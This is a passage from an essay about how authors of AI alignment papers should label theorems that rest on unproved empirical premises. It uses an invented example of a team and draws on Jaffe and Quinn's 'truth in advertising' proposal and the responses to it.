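| 0 | 90 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 87.5 | 27 |
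| 0.5 | 77.5 | 34 |
| 1 | 65 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | None |

This is more useful than the original theorem, because a reader who doubts that every gain will be at least two points may find a minimum of 1.5 easier to believe. Someone who gives the original premise a probability of 0.3 might give the weaker one 0.5. The claim that a model scores 90 by setting 34 then has a probability of about 0.69, if the proof has a 0.95 probability of being correct and the claim has a 0.4 probability of being true when the argument fails. But the weaker premise has to hold for nine more untested steps, so some readers may give it less than 0.5.

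Without the theorem, the team still has three curves that rise steadily over the first ten settings. These are decent evidence that a similar model would also improve over that range, and weaker evidence about settings 11 and 12. Any prediction about setting 25 depends almost entirely on the assumption that the pattern continues, with or without the proof.

### Labels and abstracts

Authors can do much of this weighing for their readers by labeling unproved claims. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed labeling rules, which they called "truth in advertising", for papers that offer mathematical ideas without complete proofs. Such papers would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They would also include a word such as "speculative" in the title, because a title reappears whenever someone cites the paper.

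Most alignment theorems need a slight change in labeling. If the proof is complete, "theorem" is the right word for the conditional statement, but the premise is speculative and should be labeled that way. The invented team could rename Assumption 1 "Empirical Conjecture 1" and begin its theorem with "If Empirical Conjecture 1 holds". *STRABLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for machine learning on tables containing text, reproduces a conference checklist under which authors should already state or reference all assumptions in the theorem itself. Its helpful answer to the checklist's question about theory lists five numbered assumptions and points to the section that relaxes the basic setting, in which the noise has the same variance everywhere.

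An abstract has room to state both the condition and the range of the evidence. The invented team could write, "If each step adds at least two points, a model that starts at 40 reaches 90 within 25 steps. Three models gained this much per step up to setting 10, the highest we tested." Before including a theorem, authors can ask themselves, as Lipton and Steinhardt recommend, whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working.

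### Whether caution would discourage useful theory

Jaffe and Quinn's proposal annoyed many mathematicians. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, found its tone authoritarian and thought it would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". New ideas are often dubious at first. Euler manipulated series that do not converge, and William Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty, but mathematics benefited from both. In the same collection, Morris Hirsch defends scientists who write "we assume the random variables are independent" to get on with a story about how a real system behaves. Experiments are supposed to validate the story later, and Hirsch calls this use of mathematics harmless and indispensable. Lipton and Steinhardt heard a similar worry about machine learning, that high standards might keep out unusual ideas. They replied that authors should share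 an idea even if they have to break the guidelines to do so.

The objection is a good argument against a rule that would stop people publishing theorems with unproved premises, but better labelling would still let them publish. Atiyah agreed with Jaffe and Quinn that distinguishing rigorous results from heuristic ones is important. Hirsch's defence depends on experiments that test the story, and researchers are less likely to run them if the result is already described as proved in the abstract.

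Hodge's case also differs from that of an alignment theorem because mathematics was enough to settle it, once better analysts supplied correct proofs. A proof cannot supply the missing evidence that language models gain two points per step. James Glimm, another contributor, notes that science requires both the hypotheses and the reasoning to be valid, a stricter standard than that of mathematics alone.

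Overclaiming can discourage theoretical work too. Jaffe and Quinn describe how a large claim with an incomplete proof can turn a subject into a "dead area", because whoever made the claim has already taken the credit and others see little reward in filling the gaps. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces, whose full proof never appeared and which, they write, became a roadblock for many investigators. A team that reports "we prove that a high enough setting makes language models safe" leaves the next team little to do except confirm it. If the paper instead presents the gain per step as a conjecture, measuring it in a fourth model counts as a new result.
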